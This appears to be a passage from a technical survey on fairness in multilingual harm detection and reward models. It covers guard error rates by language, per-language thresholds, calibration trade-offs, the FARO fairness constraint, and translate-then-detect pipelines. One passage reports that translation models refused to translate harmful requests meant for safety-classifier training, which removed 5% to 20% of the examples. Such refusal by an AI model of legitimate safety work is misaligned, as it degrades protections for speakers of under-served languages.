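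The fix was to translate examples in pairs. For each type of harmful request, the developers generated a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary, such as a question about how investigators detect arson to match a request for help committing it. They then translated both into 46 languages. These are the results for requests in PolyGuard's 17-language test, for guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters:

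| Language or group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B (%) | Harmful missed, 0.8B (%) | Harmless flagged, 4B (%) | Harmful missed, 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Thai | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Hindi | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |

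Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers now face about as many false flags as English speakers, so script alone no longer has much effect for these languages. Hindi and Thai speakers face about three times as many. The size of the improvement is unknown without the same figures for the unbalanced version.

The developers blame the poor Hindi and Thai results on a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the share was even lower for the European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), and the guard did much better in those languages. Poor translations or a weak underlying model are more plausible causes. HaloGuard 2.0 also did worst in Hindi and Thai on this collection, so faults in the test's translations may contribute.

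Translation was also least reliable where data was scarcest. Some translation models refused to translate harmful requests, which typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language. One Swahili refusal passed a keyword check and entered the data as a harmless example. An automated check that translations kept their harmful meaning rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic translations, so the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They also told the translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari, which left out the romanised Hindi that other guards handle badly.

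Adding languages can make the guard less effective in English. At one stage, harmless translations made up 65.6% of the data, and the guard caught less harm in English until the developers limited the number of examples from each language.

### Examples and labels from the community

Balanced translations still describe harm the way English speakers express it. *CultureGuard* (2025) presents a guard trained on 386,661 examples in nine languages, some of them adapted to local culture. This guard scored 1.28% higher than PolyGuard, which was trained on about five times as many examples. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than their number, although the two guards also started from different language models.

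Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, used the same collection to train a guard for ten South Asian languages, with about 25,000 training examples in each. It did better than the earlier guard in the languages they tested. For harms tied to religion, caste and local customs, they translated Hindi examples with Google Translate. This method cannot supply insults that only Tamil speakers use, for example.

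Text written by native speakers can fill that gap, but it costs more. Testing a detector in ten languages, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts per language and three annotators per text, takes 12,000 judgements, and labelling training data would add to that.

Better instructions to annotators cost much less. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when they were shown each tweet's likely dialect. Developers could also recruit annotators who know the dialect, but few studies have tested this.

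### A separate threshold for each language

To set a threshold for one language, an operator labels a sample of messages in that language, finds the score that gives the desired miss rate, and checks the result on new messages. If 2% of messages are harmful, the operator would need to label about 5,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 harmful ones.

The benefit depends on how well the detector ranks harmful text above harmless text. The table shows the false flag rate an operator would have to accept for a given miss rate, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless texts have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread.

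| AUC | 40% missed | 20% missed | 10% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 0.81 | 16% | 34% | 52% |
| 0.59 | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| 0.54 | 54% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 60% | 80% | 90% |

In the eleven-language test, the larger guards' results match the 0.81 row for the nine-language average, the 0.59 row for Arabic and the 0.54 row for romanised Hindi. If 100 of 1,000 Arabic messages were hateful, an operator would have to block about 750 of the 900 harmless ones to catch 90 of the hateful ones. Fewer harmless messages would be blocked in ordinary traffic, because the test's harmless sentences resemble hate speech, but changing the threshold cannot make the guards better at distinguishing hateful Arabic from harmless Arabic.

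Sabadin and colleagues point out that raising a detector's sensitivity in a language where it misses more abuse also blocks more of its speakers' ordinary messages. Lowering it for a dialect lets more of its speakers' ordinary messages through, but also leaves them less protected from abuse in that dialect. They advise developers to treat a fix for false flags as unfinished until they have measured its effect on misses, and vice versa.

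Separate thresholds for each language work best when the detector ranks texts well but scores one language too high or too low. The software has to identify the language first, which is difficult for short messages, dialects and sentences that mix two languages. Abusers could also switch to the language with the most lenient threshold.

### Calibration or equal error rates

An operator might want both equal error rates across languages and a score of 0.5 that means the same risk in every language. An imperfect detector generally cannot provide both when base rates differ, as with precision in Chouldechova's formula. Choi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof of this by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

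Let p be the share of harmful messages in a language, a the average score of the harmful ones and b the average score of the harmless ones. If the detector is well calibrated, its average score over all messages equals the share that are harmful:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Rearranging gives

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If two languages have the same average score for harmful messages and the same average score for harmless ones, the left side is the same for both. The right side must then be the same too, so the languages must have equal base rates. The only exception is a perfect detector, with a = 1 and b = 0.

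The same conflict appears when a service applies a threshold. In this invented example, a detector scores every message either 0.50 or 0.02. Both scores are calibrated in both languages, and the service blocks messages that score above 0.2.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scoring 0.50 | 200, of which 100 harmful | 50, of which 25 harmful |
| Messages scoring 0.02 | 800, of which 16 harmful | 950, of which 19 harmful |
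| Base rate | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| Miss rate | 13.8% | 43.2% |
| False flag rate | 11.3% | 2.6% |

To bring language B's miss rate down to language A's, the service would have to block about 650 of the messages that scored 0.02, and only 13 of those would be harmful. An operator has to decide whether equal protection is worth blocking that many harmless messages. Better detection would give more of language B's harmful messages high scores, so the service could match the miss rates while blocking fewer harmless ones.

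### Fairness constraints on the reward model

A developer can also correct the reward before it shapes a policy. Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), the method that Choi and colleagues propose, adds a fairness constraint to the training of a reward model. FARO limits how far groups may differ in the average probability that the model gives to the answers people chose, and the developer picks one of three versions:

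- Demographic parity compares the averages over all of each group's pairs.
- Equalised odds compares them separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- Counterfactual fairness compares them among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

The training program minimises

preference loss + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap)

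and increases λ while the gap is too large. To save computation, it compares every group with a single reference group. If the allowed gap is 3 points, two other groups can still differ from each other by 6.

All three constraints concern how well the reward model agrees with annotators' preferences. If annotators in every group prefer answers in standard English, the model can meet the constraints and still penalise a dialect.

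The main theorem compares a policy trained with the constrained reward and one trained with an ordinary reward. Both start from the same reference model and have the same KL penalty:

group gap with the constrained reward ≤ group gap with the ordinary reward + ε

The error term ε shrinks with longer and more precise training of the reward model.

The proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward produces a smaller gap in the policy, but this is not always true. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers to 50% of group A's questions and 20% of group B's. With β at 1, a reward that favours the better answer by 1 point in both groups raises these shares to 73% and 40%. A reward that favours it by 1 point in group A and 2.4 points in group B would violate demographic parity but bring both groups to 73%. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that the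 reference model already treats the groups alike.

Another result limits how much training with any reward can widen the gap:

group gap after training ≤ group gap before + √(2 × KL)

If the KL divergence between the two models is 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5, the limit is 100 points, so the guarantee no longer excludes any outcome.

Choi and colleagues tested the method with three small language models. They trained the reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records who gave them, and used the finished reward models to choose answers on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. These are the bias scores on questions that do not contain enough information to answer (0 is unbiased):

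| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never dropped by more than 2 points. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained without a constraint, so ordinary preference training may explain part of the improvement.

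In a second test, the reward models picked one of ten answers to prompts about different groups. This greatly reduced toxicity for Gemma, as measured by a Detoxify classifier, but had only a small effect for the other two models. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against minorities.

Both tests used the reward model to select answers instead of training a policy, so they don't show whether fairness carries over to a trained policy. The method also requires a group label for each preference pair, and its guarantees are weakest when the smallest group has little data.

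### Altered training pairs and matched prompts

Data augmentation is a simpler correction. Kumar and colleagues had found that the statement "I am a woman." could change a reward model's score. To correct this, they made three extra copies of every training pair and put randomly chosen identity statements before the answers. They kept the original preference, so the statements no longer helped predict which answer was better.

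The retrained model, based on Llama 2, was much less likely to rank a worse answer higher because of such a statement, and it lost little accuracy. Training with statements about gender also reduced the effect of statements about race, but less than training with statements about race did. This method can require up to four times as much training data. It might also work for dialects if developers put each dialect equally often in better and worse answers, but they would need natural examples of each one.

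Demir and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and tried four corrections during GRPO training, using their matched pairs of prompts:

| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Penalises different next-token probabilities for the two prompts | Answers begin alike and then drift apart |
| Reward symmetrisation | Averages an answer's scores under both prompts | Adds irrelevant paragraphs about the group |
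| Reward matching | Penalises a gap between the two prompts' average rewards | The two prompts' scores may not be comparable |
| Transformed reward matching | Scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, with the words for race or gender swapped | Still adds some irrelevant remarks |

Transformed reward matching received the best ratings from the language models that judged open-ended answers. Rewards on other prompts rose about as much as in ordinary training, so the correction did little harm to general quality. The method requires the reward model to score every answer under two prompts.

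All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. They covered only women and men, and Black and white people. Someone also has to decide when group membership should change the advice, as it sometimes should in medicine. Demir and colleagues call their own labels contestable.

### Translating before detection

A service can translate a message into English and run an English toxicity classifier on the translation, instead of classifying the original text directly. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this in 17 languages with four translation systems and eight open classifiers, using text that people had written and labelled. When no direct classifier had been trained on similar data, the best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. When a direct classifier had been trained on similar data,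 translation had the higher AUC in only three of seven languages.

These totals slightly favour translation because its best result came from a larger set of combinations. Translation still did better than a single multilingual classifier in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations, so it could raise average performance and still widen the gap between languages. Slurs and taboo expressions often have no English equivalent, and general language models sometimes refused to translate toxic messages. Further training on translation made one model refuse less often, but could also reduce detection accuracy in languages with little data.

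### Combining detectors and human review

A service can run two detectors and block a message if either one flags it, or only if both do. If the toxicity classifier and PolyGuard made independent errors on the romanised Hindi sentences, combining them would give these results:

| Rule | Hate caught | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 81% | 58% | 24 points |
| PolyGuard alone | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
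| Block if either flags | 93% | 82% | 11 points |
| Block if both flag | 49% | 33% | 16 points |

Neither combination separates hate from harmless text as well as the classifier alone. Choosing the best detector for each language looks more promising, since the classifier ranked the romanised Hindi sentences better than any guard did. This requires a labelled test in each language, and a service would have to run and maintain several detectors.

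Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them, instead of acting automatically. This works well if the detector's scores are informative. In the invented example with two languages, reviewers of language B would find one harmful message in every two that scored 0.50. But 43% of the harmful messages in that language scored 0.02, and reviewers would have to read 50 messages with that score to find one. Reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged messages, because a detector that works poorly in a language can give harmful messages very low scores.

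Review on this scale is impossible for training data, because one per cent of C4 is 3.65 million pages. People can check samples and correct the filter, but software has to classify nearly every page.

### Masking names without name lists

In some documents, names appear in predictable places, such as after "Patient name:" or in the sender line of an email, so a detector can find them whatever they look like. A hospital can also take the patient's name from its own records and search the notes for it. This search protects rare names as well as common ones, but it misses misspellings and the names of relatives, and most web pages have no such records to draw on.

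Developers can also train a detector to rely more on context by replacing the names in its training text with names from many traditions. In an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, more varied names narrowed one tool's racial gap. However, a detector that relies too much on context may miss names in lists with no surrounding text and mask the names of products or pets.

Another option is to mask a name throughout a document once the detector has found it anywhere. If a name appears five times and the detector misses 30% of mentions at random, this rule cuts the chance that at least one mention remains from 83% to 0.2%, because the detector would have to miss all five. If the detector instead never recognises 30% of names, the rule doesn't help the people with those names. The rule can also damage text, since software that finds a person called Will or Faith might mask those words everywhere.

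There is little published evidence on how much structure or context narrows the gap between naming traditions.

### Sensitive labels and private messages

Many of these remedies require knowing which group a person or text belongs to. Asking people for their race or gender creates sensitive records, and guessing from their writing introduces errors. In the earlier dialect example, wrong group labels made a true gap of 10 points look like 6. With labels that poor, a constraint limiting the measured gap to 3 points would allow a true gap of 5. Matched sentences avoid the problem in audits, because the researcher chooses the dialect or identity word and needs no information about users.

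Sabadin and colleagues argue that detectors should classify messages by what they do instead of by their vocabulary. They give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. This may be an attempt to isolate the child if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A detector can distinguish the two cases only if it has information about who is writing and what they have said before.

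As Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge, this means analysing more ordinary private conversation. Using translation services and human reviewers also exposes messages to more systems and people. Everyone whose conversations the service reads would lose some privacy, while the gain in protection is uncertain. No public test set yet contains such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, so researchers cannot tell whether judging behaviour would serve languages more equally.
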